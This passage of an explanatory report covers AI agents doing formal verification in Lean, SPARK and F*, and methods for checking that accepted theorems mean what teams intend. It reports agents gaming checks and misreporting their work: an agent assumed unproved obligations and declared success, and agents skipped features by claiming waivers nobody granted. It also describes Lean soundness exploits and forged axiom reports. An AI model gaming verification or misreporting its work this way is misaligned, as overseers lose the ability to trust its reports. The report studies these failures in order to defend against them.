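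The first audit found that 1,091 propositions had become "True", a statement that Lean can prove at once whatever the compiler does. It also found that the main build file imported none of the translated modules, so a build that appeared to cover the whole project successfully had compiled only that one file. The agents reconnected the modules and restored the propositions before the team relied on any further build.

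One of the subtler findings concerned the definition of list membership. The Rocq source defines it by two cases, in which an item is either at the head of the list or somewhere in the rest. The Lean version instead stated that the list contains some equal item. The definitions are logically equivalent and the project built without errors, but proofs elsewhere needed the two cases. Reviewers classed the finding as major rather than critical, and the agents restored the original form.

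The team completed eleven broad reviews of the definitions. The number of units with a critical finding peaked at 104 and fell to one in the last broad review. A recheck of two repaired units then closed the remaining findings. A unit could have a critical finding merely for lack of evidence, and the same issue could appear in several rounds, so these figures are not defect counts. Separate reviews of the list of proof obligations kept finding missing obligations and mismatched interfaces.

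Review and repair used about 59% of the language-model tokens that the project recorded. The third round found the last problem whose repair had wide consequences, so Wang and colleagues think they could have stopped earlier. They could not have known this at the time, and a late repair to a shared definition could have invalidated many finished proofs.

The audit ended with a decision to accept 4,908 proof targets, of which 170 already had proofs. Acceptance meant that agents could start proving the other 4,738 without changing their statements. In the final round on the list of obligations, 25 units had no accepted result, so acceptance did not establish that every unit had passed review. The expert also waived two planned checks, a complete review cycle and an external review of the whole, and the team recorded them as waived, not as passed. Acceptance also did not prove that the Lean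 and Rocq versions mean the same thing.

The proof work then exposed two defects in floating-point arithmetic that the audits had missed. In one, converting 1.0 from single to double precision and then to an integer gave 0. In the other, two assumptions had been dropped from a theorem. The team reopened the affected statements only after the agents had proved in Lean that they were false. The project's rules did not allow a statement to be changed just because the search for a proof had failed, so nobody could weaken a theorem merely because it was hard to prove.

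The agents eventually proved all 4,908 targets, but the evidence that the port matches the original still consists of reviews and tests. For 18,807 programs compiled with optimization, the two compilers produced identical intermediate code after each of nine stages. The researchers also deliberately broke individual stages, and the comparison detected every fault. But these tests check only the compiler, and the theorem also depends on a formal definition of what C programs mean. If that definition treated too many programs as having undefined behaviour, the theorem would guarantee less, and these tests would not detect the error.

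### Security software in Ada/SPARK

CompCert4Lean had an original to copy, whereas for *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp had agents write most of the software from published standards. They used SPARK, a subset of the Ada programming language designed for formal analysis, and its verifier GNATprove. GNATprove turns a program into proof obligations, which are individual facts to prove, such as that an array index stays within bounds. It proved 49,280 obligations for this software.

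| Software | Thousands of lines | Proof obligations | Strongest result proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic library | 33.1 | 34,820 | Correct results for the hash functions, AES and X25519; mainly no run-time errors for the rest |
| Hash map | 1.8 | 5,039 | Correct results |
| TLS 1.3 and Matrix chat client | 15.0 | 3,496 | No run-time errors |
| Certificate authority | 17.3 | 2,696 | Correct parsing; no run-time errors in the signature code |
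| IKEv2, for private networks | 6.7 | 2,039 | No run-time errors |
| SSH transport | 3.8 | 1,190 | No run-time errors |

The total number of obligations doesn't measure how much of the software's behaviour is correct. For the network protocols, the proofs rule out faults such as overflows and reads outside an array, but they don't show that the program follows the protocol. About a tenth of the obligations come from the hash map, which a person wrote.

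The paper estimates that supervising the agent took 20 to 40 times less time than comparable verification by hand. The higher figure comes from one program, FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers. A junior developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 working hours, to write a comparable implementation and prove that it had no run-time errors. Supervising the agent took about six hours. The lower figure also counts time spent on review and on writing reusable instructions for the agent. Philipp calls the comparison illustrative, and applying it to other projects would be risky. It involves a single developer and doesn't cover the effort of proving that FrodoKEM computes the right result, since neither version had such a proof.

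FrodoKEM also contained a defect that the proof missed. One routine always put two bits of the message into each coefficient, which is right for the smallest version of the scheme but wrong for the larger ones. The code passed every proof obligation and the official tests for the smallest version, and the fault showed up only when it was run against the test data for the larger versions.

In the SSH program, the agent swapped two inputs when it computed the encryption keys. The standard specifies hashing a shared secret K, then a value H, then a letter X, but the agent's code put X before H. The opening exchange with another computer still worked because it depends only on H. The first encrypted packet then failed against OpenSSH, a widely used independent implementation. No theorem specified the order of the inputs, so the proofs could not cover it.

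Timing needed its own check, because a program can compute the right result and still reveal a secret through how long it takes. The project measured this leakage with two testing tools and used the results to decide whether the agent's work passed.

The agent's behaviour depended on how strong the checks were. When it could not prove some obligations for the encryption scheme ML-KEM, it told the verifier to assume them and reported success. A person noticed, and Philipp added a rule against such assumptions to the agent's instructions. The agent then marked many parts of the code as outside the scope of proof. A complete ban on such marking would not have worked, because some code, such as code for network access, legitimately belongs outside that scope.

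Philipp's trust manifest, described above, is a later answer to this problem. When Philipp planted defects to test it, the tool that compares code with the manifest missed a forbidden assumption in an included file with an unusual extension and a bypass split across two lines. The verified checkers rejected every false proof in the same trial. Unlike the checkers, the scripts that enforced the rules of the process were not protected by proofs, so they needed audits too.

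### Fewer audits: the F* method and Axon

Some projects do more of this work before the agent starts. *Rubrics, Templates, and Audits*, a guide from the project behind the proof-oriented language F*, describes a rubric that sets the criteria for judging the agent's work, a template that gives the agent a pattern to follow, and an audit that covers what the rubric leaves out.

The guide's example is a proof that reversing a list twice gives back the original. The rubric is the exact theorem, and any proof of it that F* accepts is sufficient. The template can include instructions for running F*, with a setting that turns every unproved assumption into an error. The auditor asks whether the agent changed any definition, whether it ran F* as instructed, and whether the function reverses lists. The last question needs its own check because a function that returns its input unchanged also satisfies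 the theorem. One such check is to prove that the function turns [1; 2; 3] into [3; 2; 1].

A fixed rubric would stop an agent from adding a premise to the mail kernel's theorem, but it would not have prevented finding 7 if the team itself had written S ≤ P in the rubric. The guide acknowledges that the method works best when people already know what they want to prove and can state it formally.

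Rinard's project relied even less on audits. His compiler, Axon, translates a small language inspired by Fortran into assembly code for ARM processors, and the agent developed it in 34 days. Rinard read neither the verified code nor the optimizations, which have no correctness proofs of their own. Each optimization produces a certificate that the new program matches the old one, and the compiler discards the optimization if a verified checker rejects the certificate.

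This is a sound reason to skip the code, but the theorems also depend on definitions that no proof can justify. About 200 lines define the source language and about 500 define the target machine. Rinard scanned them and found them broadly plausible, but did not attempt a rigorous audit. In one known mismatch, the machine definition rounds twice in a combined multiply-and-add instruction, whereas the real processor rounds once. Testing also showed that the compiler was using register x18, which macOS reserves. A proof could easily have missed this because the definition describes the processor, not the operating system's rules.

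Rinard also co-wrote *CompCert4Lean*, so the projects probably differ because of their tasks more than because of a general view of audits. A port has to match its source in thousands of places, while Axon had no original to match. The mail kernel has no original either, but it is small enough for a reviewer to examine every definition closely. Skipping the definitions would save little time and leave the meaning of the theorem unchecked.

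### Whether model reviewers share the author's blind spots

If one copy of a language model writes a theorem and another reviews it, both may misread the requirement in the same way. Philipp acknowledges that almost all the agents in that project used the same model, and that giving them separate contexts did not make their errors independent.

Suppose 10% of critical defects lie in a blind spot that all reviewers share, and each reviewer independently misses 20% of the remaining defects. One reviewer would then miss 28% of all critical defects, and three reviewers together would miss about 11%. A team that assumed the reviewers' errors were fully independent would expect three reviewers to miss only about 2%. Adding more reviewers with the same blind spot could never reduce the share of missed defects below 10%.

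Even so, copies of the same model can find serious mistakes when they start with a fresh context. Philipp's agents wrote a formal definition of a language that Verus uses internally, together with a validator for Verus's translation of it. The definition failed four of its six reviews, although the validator had reported complete success every time. One reviewer constructed an input that two parts of the system read differently, and the system certified a false result. The team kept the input as a permanent test. These reviews are good evidence that a fresh context helps, but they can't show how many mistakes no reviewer found.

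Checks that don't depend on a model's judgment are a stronger reply. OpenSSH, for example, rejected the packet with the wrong keys regardless of what the agent believed about the standard. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a formal statement that passed a review based on translating it back into ordinary language. A later review of the proof found that the statement's premises contradicted each other, so any conclusion would have followed from them. The project then added an automatic check for such cases. The next section covers this and other ways to test a theorem's meaning.

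A team can also use models from different developers. Philipp expects this to reduce shared errors, and *The Prover Is the Judge* proposes having independent agents write separate implementations from the same standard. Neither paper measures the benefit. Models trained on similar text may still share misunderstandings, so a second model is useful but a poor replacement for tests against real software or for a person who knows the requirement.

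The most important reader for the mail kernel is someone on the team who can explain what "approve each message" means. That person can check a few short definitions in an afternoon, while model reviewers search for counterexamples and machines rerun them.

### What people still decide

In the CompCert4Lean project, the expert sent the agents 1,071 substantive messages. About 89% organised the work and 11% reviewed or discussed technical matters, and only three messages gave technical direction. In one of these, the expert suggested replacing the 1,091 "True" propositions with Lean's placeholder for missing content. The agent pointed out that this would leave the statements undefined, and proposed restoring each exact statement and leaving only its proof for later. The expert agreed. These counts suggest that people can leave much of the proof work to agents while directing the project, but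 the counts don't measure how long the expert spent reading or how much each decision mattered.

People still have to settle what a requirement means when its wording allows two readings. In the study of Linux utilities, an auditing agent that found a real ambiguity had to refer it to a person. Similarly, if a reviewer approves a message and the agent then corrects a spelling mistake in it, the mail team has to decide whether the approval still counts, though agents can explain the consequences of each answer.

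Someone also has to decide whether the theorems cover enough properties. Philipp notes that the main theorem about one verified checker would still hold if the checker secretly copied its input elsewhere. Likewise, a mail kernel could satisfy the quota and approval theorems while also writing every message to a public file. A reviewer may notice that no theorem rules this out, but the team must decide whether to prove another property, test for it or accept the risk.

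A named person should approve each accepted risk. Shafique and colleagues found that agents often skipped a feature by claiming that someone had waived it, although the plan contained no such waiver and the human operator had not approved one. The mail team's records should therefore include who granted each exception, for which snapshot, and why.

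## Checking that the theorems say what the team means

When a proof checker accepts the mail kernel's theorem, the team knows that the theorem follows from its premises and definitions. But the project leader wants to know that the agent can't send a fourth external message, or one that nobody approved. She could wrongly conclude this from a correct proof if the premises can never hold, the conclusion is weak, a definition makes the property trivial, the model differs from the source code, or the program never calls the function in the theorem.

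*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle et al., 2026) measured how little an accepted proof may establish. The team used an existing method to have Claude Opus 4.7 write 1,640 Dafny programs for HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming tasks. Dafny accepted 99.1% of them, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, the clause that states what a function's result must satisfy, and only 1.9% had one that used a definition from the specification. For most of the programs, Dafny proved facts such as termination but assumed the expected results of the worked examples.

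The 1.9% is not the share of meaningful specifications. Vempaty and colleagues point out that a postcondition can be meaningful without using an outside definition, and that one that uses such a definition is empty if the definition is always true.

### Premises and conclusions

Suppose a developer has the team's usual workflow in mind and adds a premise to the theorem.

```
for every trace with at least one input:
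  if some message has an unused approval before every input,
  then S ≤ 3, and S(m) ≤ P(m) for every m
```

The kernel starts with A(m) = 0 for every m, so there is no unused approval before the first input. No trace satisfies the premise, so the theorem would hold even for a kernel that sent everything.

The direct check is to exhibit a trace that satisfies the premises and in which the kernel does some work. If the developer had left out "with at least one input", the empty trace, in which nothing happens, would have satisfied the premise. For the mail team, a suitable trace would be one in which the kernel sends three messages and then rejects a fourth request. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) go further in *LARK*, a system that verifies programs for graphics processors. Each of its certificates includes a proof that the premises can hold for every permitted input.

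Another check is to keep the premises and try to prove the negation of the conclusion. If the team can prove both S ≤ 3 and S > 3 from the same premises, then no trace satisfies those premises. It is also worth trying to prove the negation of the whole theorem before agents spend days trying to prove the theorem itself, because a proof of the negation would show that the theorem is false. The team learns little from a failed attempt at either proof, because the proof may just be hard to find.

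*Beyond LLM Judge* describes a tool that automatically checks for contradictory premises. It replaces the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary statement, keeps the old proof, and compiles it again. If the proof still compiles, it didn't depend on the conclusion, most likely because the premises contradict each other. But this test can miss a contradiction that the proof doesn't use. The mail kernel's proof by induction doesn't need the developer's extra premise, so it would fail to compile with a different conclusion, and the tool would report nothing.

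Premises can also be possible to satisfy but too narrow. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote specifications for small programs under three sets of instructions. For one program with a loop, two of the three specifications covered only inputs of zero or less. The verifier could prove these claims, but a separate check rejected them because they left out required inputs. The model avoided the mistake when it had detailed guidance on scope and vacuity. On another program, it made the same mistake with that guidance but not without it, so written advice is a poor substitute for the check.

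A weak conclusion is harder to notice when the premises are fine:

```
after every trace:  q ≤ 3
```

The quota q never exceeds 3, because it starts at 3 and no rule raises it. A theorem stating this would stay true if a programmer deleted the instruction that lowers q after a send, and the kernel could then send any number of approved messages. The team can test for this problem by deleting the instruction and running the proof again. If the proof still passes, the theorem doesn't limit how many messages the kernel can send.

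Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) applied this check on a large scale in *SWE-Proof*, which attaches formal specifications and proofs to 500 real issues from Python projects. Each specification had to reject the code from before the fix, and all 1,709 earlier versions failed verification. The researchers also made small changes to correct programs, one at a time, in this set and an extension to larger tasks. The verifiers rejected 25,163 of the 25,457 altered programs. An altered program that passes doesn't always reveal a weak specification, because the change may affect only a value that the specification deliberately leaves free. The researchers therefore required each specification to reject at least 80% of its altered programs.

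A Lean proof written for one version of a program can break after a harmless change, even though the theorem is still true, so a failed proof doesn't show that the theorem rules out a broken kernel. To be sure that it does, the team should find a trace on which that kernel violates the theorem.

### Definitions, models and unused functions

A strong-looking theorem can rest on a faulty definition:

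```
S := the number of outputs of the form deliver(m)
after every trace:  S ≤ 3
```

The kernel outputs send(m), and deliver(m) is left over from an earlier draft, so S is always 0. The 1,091 propositions that had turned into "True" in CompCert4Lean were an extreme case of the same defect.

Testing the property on handwritten traces exposes this problem. The team writes out a few traces and decides which are acceptable. A trace with three approved sends is acceptable, but one with four sends or an unapproved send is not. With the definition above, the property S ≤ 3 wrongly accepts the trace with four sends. People have to write the bad traces themselves because a correct kernel never produces them.

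Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list. Its specification defines any result of zero or more as correct, so a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes verification. Testing the specification with one known wrong answer reveals the problem. Their own system requires every verified program to have a postcondition that uses a definition from the specification, but on two sets of Rust tasks, 11.5% and 14.8% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests. These failures suggest weak specifications, although faults in the tools or tests could also have caused them.

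Sometimes a team can test every possible case. Zhai and colleagues found that a verified word-splitting function relied on a definition of whitespace that included only four of the 29 characters Python recognises. They compared the repaired definition with Python's behaviour on all 1,114,112 Unicode code points. Most properties have too many cases for this, and a sample can miss the exceptions. *Beyond LLM Judge* tests mathematical identities at sampled points and warns that a statement that wrongly includes a few isolated points can pass if the sample misses them.

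A sound theorem about a model may also fail to describe the source code:

```
proved model:     send if q > 0 and A(m) > 0
deployed source:  send if q ≥ 0 and A(m) > 0
```

The deployed version sends a fourth approved message. Running both versions on four approvals followed by the four matching requests reveals the difference. The rules describing the programming language can also differ from the language itself. An early version of Zhai and colleagues' rules for Python gave 1 as the remainder of 7 divided by −3, whereas Python gives −2.

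Ma and colleagues compared their formal programs with the real repository code on 187.9 million inputs and found no disagreements. For the Lean versions, they had to test a Python translation of the formal program, so a translation error could hide a difference. Other mismatches come from what the model leaves out. LARK's model of a graphics processor has unlimited memory, and Zhang and colleagues say their theorems therefore don't rule out writes beyond the memory a program really has.

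Even an accurate theorem is useless to the team if it concerns the wrong function:

```
theorem:  the outputs of step satisfy S ≤ 3, and S(m) ≤ P(m) for every m
harness:  if step_v2(request) = send(m), call the mail tool
```

To catch this, a reviewer traces the code back from the mail tool to the function whose result decides whether the tool runs. The theorem should be about that version of that function. The team can record this path for each requirement and repeat the check whenever the build changes. They can also run a quick check in a test environment by changing step to reject everything, rebuilding the program, and requesting an approved message. If the message goes out, the program isn't relying on step.

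Ma and colleagues had to guard against a similar gap, because an agent could verify a trivial program and then submit an unrelated repair to the real code. They had three model judges compare the verified program with the repair. The judges rejected 24 of the 4,987 submissions that reached them, all because the program and the repair behaved differently.

### Restating the theorem without its comments

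The weak theorem q ≤ 3 could easily pass review if the comment above it reads "at most three external messages per task", because the reviewer would see the comment first and then assume that the formula matches it.

*Beyond LLM Judge* removes the comments. One agent then reads the formal statement and every definition it uses, and restates them in ordinary English with all variables and conditions. Another agent compares the restatement with the original source. For the mail theorem, the first agent might write "the remaining quota never exceeds three". Comparing that with the requirement would show that the theorem doesn't cover sending.

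They combined this method with a direct comparison by a model, numerical tests and the automatic vacuity checks. On 471 labelled statements from their own project, the combination accepted 105, and 5 of those were wrong. GPT-5.5 alone, asked whether each formal statement matched its source, accepted 178, and 28 of those were wrong. On ProofNet, an outside collection of undergraduate mathematics, 9.2% of the statements the combination accepted were wrong, compared with 14.8% for GPT-5.5 alone.

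The combination also raised more false alarms, flagging 45.1% of the correct statements in the first set, compared with 17.6% for GPT-5.5 alone. Checking these would add many hours of review for a library with thousands of theorems, but the mail kernel has only a few theorems, so it is practical for its team to use the stricter method. The results don't show how much of the improvement came from the restatement.

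### SWE-Proof's adversarial audit

The checks so far mostly look for one known kind of defect. Ma and colleagues also gave language models the job of attacking each specification in any way they could. Each auditor had one of four roles:

- *Fidelity* auditors looked for an unjustified step in the argument that connects the verified program to the real code.
- *Strength* auditors tried to write a program that a reader of the issue would call wrong but that passed verification.
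- *Faithfulness* auditors tried to describe a situation in which the specification and the issue disagreed.
- *Disclosure* auditors tried to work out the fix from the material that a tested agent would receive, since such a leak would spoil the benchmark.

The auditors couldn't see the accepted fix, and their opinions alone didn't decide the outcome. If a strength auditor produced a wrong program, for example, the researchers ran the verifier on it. Successful attacks became permanent tests, and the specification went back for revision.

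Auditors in all four roles examined 3,002 packages, each with a specification and supporting evidence for one issue in one specification language. Fidelity auditors found two problems, strength auditors two, faithfulness auditors none and disclosure auditors 18. Two strength audits were inconclusive. The researchers had already repaired the packages after earlier attacks, so these low numbers don't measure the auditors' skill.

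To calibrate the method, they used specifications that Claude Opus 4.8 had written while solving the issues. A separate panel of three model judges scored each specification on whether it admitted all legitimate inputs, allowed correct programs, excluded wrong ones, made only true assumptions about existing code, and covered all the behaviour the issue required. A specification passed only if a majority of the judges accepted it on all five.

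| What the agent had to write | Verification language | Specifications rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A specification and a program that satisfies it | Nagini | 54.0% in the main results; 49.2% to 52.0% in four runs in the appendix |
| The same | Velvet | 40.0% |
| The same | Lean | 38.6% |
| A specification, a verified program and a repair to the real code | Nagini | 63.6% |

The two sets of Nagini figures in the first row differ slightly, but both are close to half. The usual reason for rejection was missing behaviour. On average across the three languages, 42.5% of the specifications in the first three rows didn't cover everything the issue required. A mail specification that limited the number of messages but omitted approvals would fail for the same reason, even if its quota theorem were correct.

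The 63.6% comes from a later audit of 2,000 specifications by a stronger model, which had no access to earlier verdicts. Its three judges agreed closely. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and about 0 for chance agreement, was 0.861 for coverage of the issue and 0.871 for the overall verdict. But all three judges were the same model, so they could make the same mistake.

Comparing the audit results with the repairs is more informative, because the judges saw neither the repairs nor their test results. The accompanying repair failed to resolve the issue 22.3% of the time when the specification failed the audit, and 2.1% of the time when the specification passed. The odds of failure were about 13.5 times as high for rejected specifications (95% confidence interval 7.96 to 22.93). Difficult issues may explain part of this, since they can lead to both bad specifications and bad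 repairs. Most repairs with a rejected specification still passed the tests, so the audit is a poor way to predict whether any one repair will fail.

Good specifications can be worth the effort. When given a correct specification, the agent resolved about 95% of the 500 issues, compared with 85.0% without one. Writing its own specification brought no real gain. The benefit disappeared on a set of larger tasks, where the agent resolved 55.8% to 59.9% with a supplied formal specification and 61.2% with no help.

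### A test with known defects

Agreement between judges can't show how many defects they all missed. Zhai and colleagues therefore planted defects and checked whether an auditor found them. They chose 12 HumanEval tasks and prepared a clean and a defective package for each. The packages used K, a framework for defining the rules of a programming language and proving claims about programs under those rules. The proofs in all 24 packages passed.

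The auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol, received one package at a time, without that package's partner or any label. The clean packages matter because an auditor that rejected everything would find every defect but be useless.

| Planted defect | Found at the first attempt | Found after retries | Clean packages accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conclusion is too weak | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| An unproved rule stands in for running part of the program | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
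| The proof concerns a different program from the source | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The rules of the programming language are wrong | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Total | 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

The auditor missed two of the 12 defective packages at first because the model provider had no spare capacity and the audits produced no report. It found both defects when the researchers allowed one retry for each. Their original plan counted the missing reports as failures, and they still treat 10 of 12 as the main result. In one of the 12 packages, the program was wrong, but an added rule skipped the faulty code and supplied the specified answer, so the proof succeeded without revealing the defect.

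The sample is too small to give a reliable detection rate. The 95% confidence interval is 55.2% to 95.3% for the original result and 75.8% to 100% after the retries. For a single class in which all 3 were found, the same method gives about 44% to 100%. No class covered premises that can never hold.

The labels also depend on one expert, who was an author, knew which package in each pair was meant to be defective, and spent about five minutes on each pair. The researchers picked tasks that were easy to inspect and planted the defects themselves. An accidental defect may be spread over several definitions or come from a misreading that the expert shares. The study is good evidence that a model can find defects that proofs don't catch, but the mail team shouldn't assume that its own auditor will find nearly all of them.

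### Matching an informal intention

If an audit produces a trace in which the kernel obeys a theorem but still sends an unapproved message, the theorem doesn't say what the team means, and anyone can confirm this by running the trace. A clean audit is weaker evidence, because it shows only that particular attacks failed within the time allowed.

Formal checking cannot prove that the theorem matches what the team wants, because it compares one formal object with another, and the team's requirement is an ordinary sentence, such as "a person approves each message before it goes out." Someone could translate that sentence into a second formal statement and prove the two statements equivalent. This would catch a mistake made in only one translation, but not a misreading shared by both, and someone would still have to compare the second statement with the sentence. Checking the theorem against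 known cases has the same limit, because a person has to decide which traces are acceptable. Ma and colleagues reach the same conclusion about their benchmark. They rely on tests and attacks to connect each specification with its issue, and they don't claim to guarantee that connection.

The team's intention may also be incomplete. Suppose the mail agent is limited to three messages per task, and it schedules a message during one task that the server sends during the next. The team may never have decided which task's limit that message counts toward. An auditor can find this case and show what the current theorem implies for it, but the project leader has to choose the rule. Until she does, the team has no settled intention for the theorem to match.

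## Checking the proof checker, compiler and runtime

Even if the mail team is satisfied with its theorems and Lean has accepted the proofs, a fault elsewhere can let the agent send a fourth message. A fault in the build or the proof checker can make a false theorem look proved, and a fault in the compiler or the computer can make the deployed program violate a true theorem.

| Part | What a failure could do | Available check |
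|---|---|---|
| Added axioms | Make a false theorem provable | List the axioms behind each theorem |
| Build scripts | Leave files out, report a success that didn't happen, or release a program that differs from the proved one | Build a clean copy in a sandbox and compare it with the released program |
| Proof checker | Accept an invalid proof | Recheck the proof with an independently written checker |
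| Translator, if the source is in another language | Give the prover a program that differs from the source | Run both versions on many inputs |
| Compiler | Turn a kernel that rejects the fourth message into one that sends it | Compare the compiled code with its definitions, or use a verified compiler |
| Runtime library | Corrupt the quota or the approvals in memory | Test with memory-checking tools and install fixes |
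| Foreign code, which the program calls but which is in another language | Return a wrong answer or corrupt memory | Record its version, test it, and state what the proof assumes about it |
| Operating system | Let another program change the kernel's memory, or restore an old copy of its state | Isolate the process, or use a verified operating-system kernel such as seL4 |
| Hardware | Flip a bit, which could change q from 0 to 4 | Use error-correcting memory |

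Every compiled Lean program uses supporting code called the runtime library, and so does Lean's official proof checker. A memory fault in that library can therefore corrupt the mail kernel's count or the checker's verdict.

### Axiom audits

Lean's logic has three standard axioms. *propext* makes logically equivalent propositions equal, *Classical.choice* picks an element from any non-empty type, and *Quot.sound* lets a proof treat related items as equal. An axiom audit lists every axiom that a theorem uses, directly or through other theorems, and rejects any that the team has not permitted.

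The audit catches problems that the editor doesn't show. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, explains that Lean's blue check marks appear beside a theorem even when that theorem relies on another whose proof is unfinished. The unfinished proof appears in the axiom list as `sorryAx`.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a contradiction proved in Lean through native evaluation, which settles a calculation by running compiled code and trusting the answer. Trail of Bits found a function for extracting part of a string whose compiled code disagreed with its logical definition. For a one-byte piece at an enormous position, the definition gives the empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole string. Together, these results prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and any statement follows from that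 contradiction. The editor showed its usual check marks beside a few lines claiming to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but the axiom list had a fourth entry, which revealed the use of native evaluation.

External checkers can't recheck such calculations because they don't have Lean's compiler. The mail kernel's proof by induction doesn't need native evaluation, so the team can forbid it.

The easiest way to audit axioms is to print the list during the build and have a script search the log. This check is unreliable because a Lean file can run code while it builds, so the file being audited can print a false axiom list to the log.

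*Proof-Carrying Evolution* (Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues, 2026) reports finding this weakness in its own project. The project used language models and classical search methods to propose spacecraft controllers, each with a mathematical certificate that a template turned into a Lean proof. The original audit read the build log. Language-model agents then attacked the process in four separate reviews, which showed that a file could forge the axiom report. The audit had accepted a proof of False, Lean's name for a proposition that can never hold.

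The repaired audit is a separate program that queries Lean directly for the axioms each theorem uses and rejects any beyond the three standard ones. A new regression test plants a false axiom and checks that the audit rejects it. All 102 Lean files cited in the paper, with 1,535 theorems, passed the new audit, so there is no sign that the weakness let a bad proof into the published results.

The repair still relies on a Lean function called *collectAxioms*. In a discussion of how to design an external checker, Rute (2025) warned against depending on this function because it is user-interface code that may have bugs. He wanted the checker to trace the axioms itself. Querying Lean directly is better than reading a log, but a team with untrusted proofs should also recheck them outside the process that built them.

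A theorem with an impossible premise, like the one in the previous section, would also pass this audit, because a premise is part of the theorem and not an axiom.

### Lean's soundness defects in 2026

A soundness defect lets a proof checker accept a proof of a false statement. Lean's developers fixed several such defects and described them in the release notes for *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*, *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*, *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)*, *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* and *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)*.

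Patrick Hulin found the defect behind the 22 July release with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Only a malicious program running in the same process as the checker could exploit it, and such a program already had simpler ways to get a false proof accepted.

The defect that Lean's developers fixed on 28 July was more serious. According to Leo de Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026), Ramana Kumar had published a supposed disproof, produced with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. The disproof exploited a missing check on certain nested data types. Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported it, and the developers pushed a fix an hour later.

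This defect also affected users of comparator, the tool that Lean's documentation recommends for untrusted proofs. Comparator builds a proof in a sandbox, exports it, and rechecks it outside the sandbox. It also compares the theorem's statement with a trusted copy. These precautions can't help if the checker that comparator runs accepts the false proof. The 10 August release fixed another defect that affected comparator users, along with others that didn't.

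Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more ways to prove False, which he had found with the company's internal models. Lean 4.33.1 fixed all three.

One bug concerned the test for whether two terms are equal. The test sometimes returns "no" for equal terms, which is normally harmless. But the checker stored the "yes" results and combined them. After confirming that a equals b and b equals c, it could return "yes" for a and c where a direct test would have returned "no", so the same comparison could give different results at different times. A crafted input used this to build a definition whose type and computation rule did not match, and derived False from it.

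Another came from a test for whether a term is a proposition. When the test couldn't determine this, it returned "no" instead of rejecting the term. This made it possible for an input to extract ordinary data from a term that Lean should have treated only as a proof.

The third was in the runtime library, which counts the references to each object in memory. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an input could push a 32-bit counter past its maximum. The runtime could then release memory that the checker was still using, and an attacker could use that error to prove False.

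| Defect | Results with other checkers |
|---|---|
| Missing check on nested data types | nanoda, written separately in Rust, made the check; lean4lean had copied the flaw |
| Equality answers that depended on earlier questions | nanoda caught both known exploits |
| Faulty test for propositions | nanoda also accepted the false proof; Lean's developers believe lean4lean doesn't have the flaw |
| Overflow of the reference counter | Checkers that don't use Lean's runtime were unaffected |

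Lean also relies on GMP, an external library for arithmetic on very large numbers. Older versions of GMP have bugs that could, in rare cases, lead Lean to a wrong conclusion, and Lean's portable Linux releases had included one of these versions. Since version 4.33.1, Lean has required GMP 6.3.0 or newer.

### A faulty checker and a false theorem

None of these defects shows that an earlier theorem was false. Lean's developers say that Selsam's three exploits need a deliberately constructed input and don't arise from ordinary source code. De Moura describes the Collatz defect as an error in the implementation, not in Lean's underlying theory. The Collatz "disproof" was invalid, but it existed only because of the defect.

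A defect in one version of the proof checker makes that version's past acceptances less reliable. The remedy is to check the proof again with a repaired version. If the proof passes, it didn't depend on that defect, though it could still depend on one that nobody has found.

The mail team should do this even though it has no reason to suspect sabotage. Its proofs come from a coding agent, and the Lean Language Reference groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones. An agent is unlikely to find such an exploit by accident while proving that S + q = 3. But language models helped find several of these defects within weeks, and rechecking a small proof takes very little time.

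Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, explain why some doubt about a proof checker always remains. The claim that a checker accepts only valid proofs covers every input it could receive, so no number of successful tests can establish it. They suggest rechecking each proof with an independent program, proving the checker correct, or keeping it small enough for people to examine.

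### What a second checker adds

A false proof can pass two checkers only if it exploits a fault in each. This is much harder if different people wrote the checkers from scratch, because they are less likely to have made the same mistake.

A false proof can pass two checkers. The Collatz "disproof" passed both the official checker and a week-old version of nanoda. The official checker never examined one expression, and the old nanoda examined it but failed to verify a name inside it. Kumar thinks the timing of the two bugs was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen a public report of the nanoda bug. Nanoda's developer had already fixed that bug, so the current version would have rejected the proof. A team that relies on two checkers has to keep both up to date.

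Whether checkers were developed independently matters more than how many there are. Lean4lean inherited the Collatz flaw because its developers had ported the relevant code from the official checker. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes an experimental variant of nanoda that probably shares many of nanoda's faults. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* describes a checker that its developer wrote from scratch. Kiota rechecked all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, in 36.8 minutes, so rechecking a mail kernel would not take too long.

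A second checker would still accept the weak theorem q ≤ 3, and it doesn't examine the compiled program.

### From the proved functions to the running program

The string function that Trail of Bits found can cause trouble even when no proof is false. Suppose the mail kernel used it to compare parts of addresses. A theorem about the kernel would describe the function's logical definition and could depend on only the three standard axioms. The deployed kernel would run the compiled code, which could give a different result. An axiom audit can miss this mismatch because it checks only whether the *proof* relied on the compiler, and the running program always relies on it.

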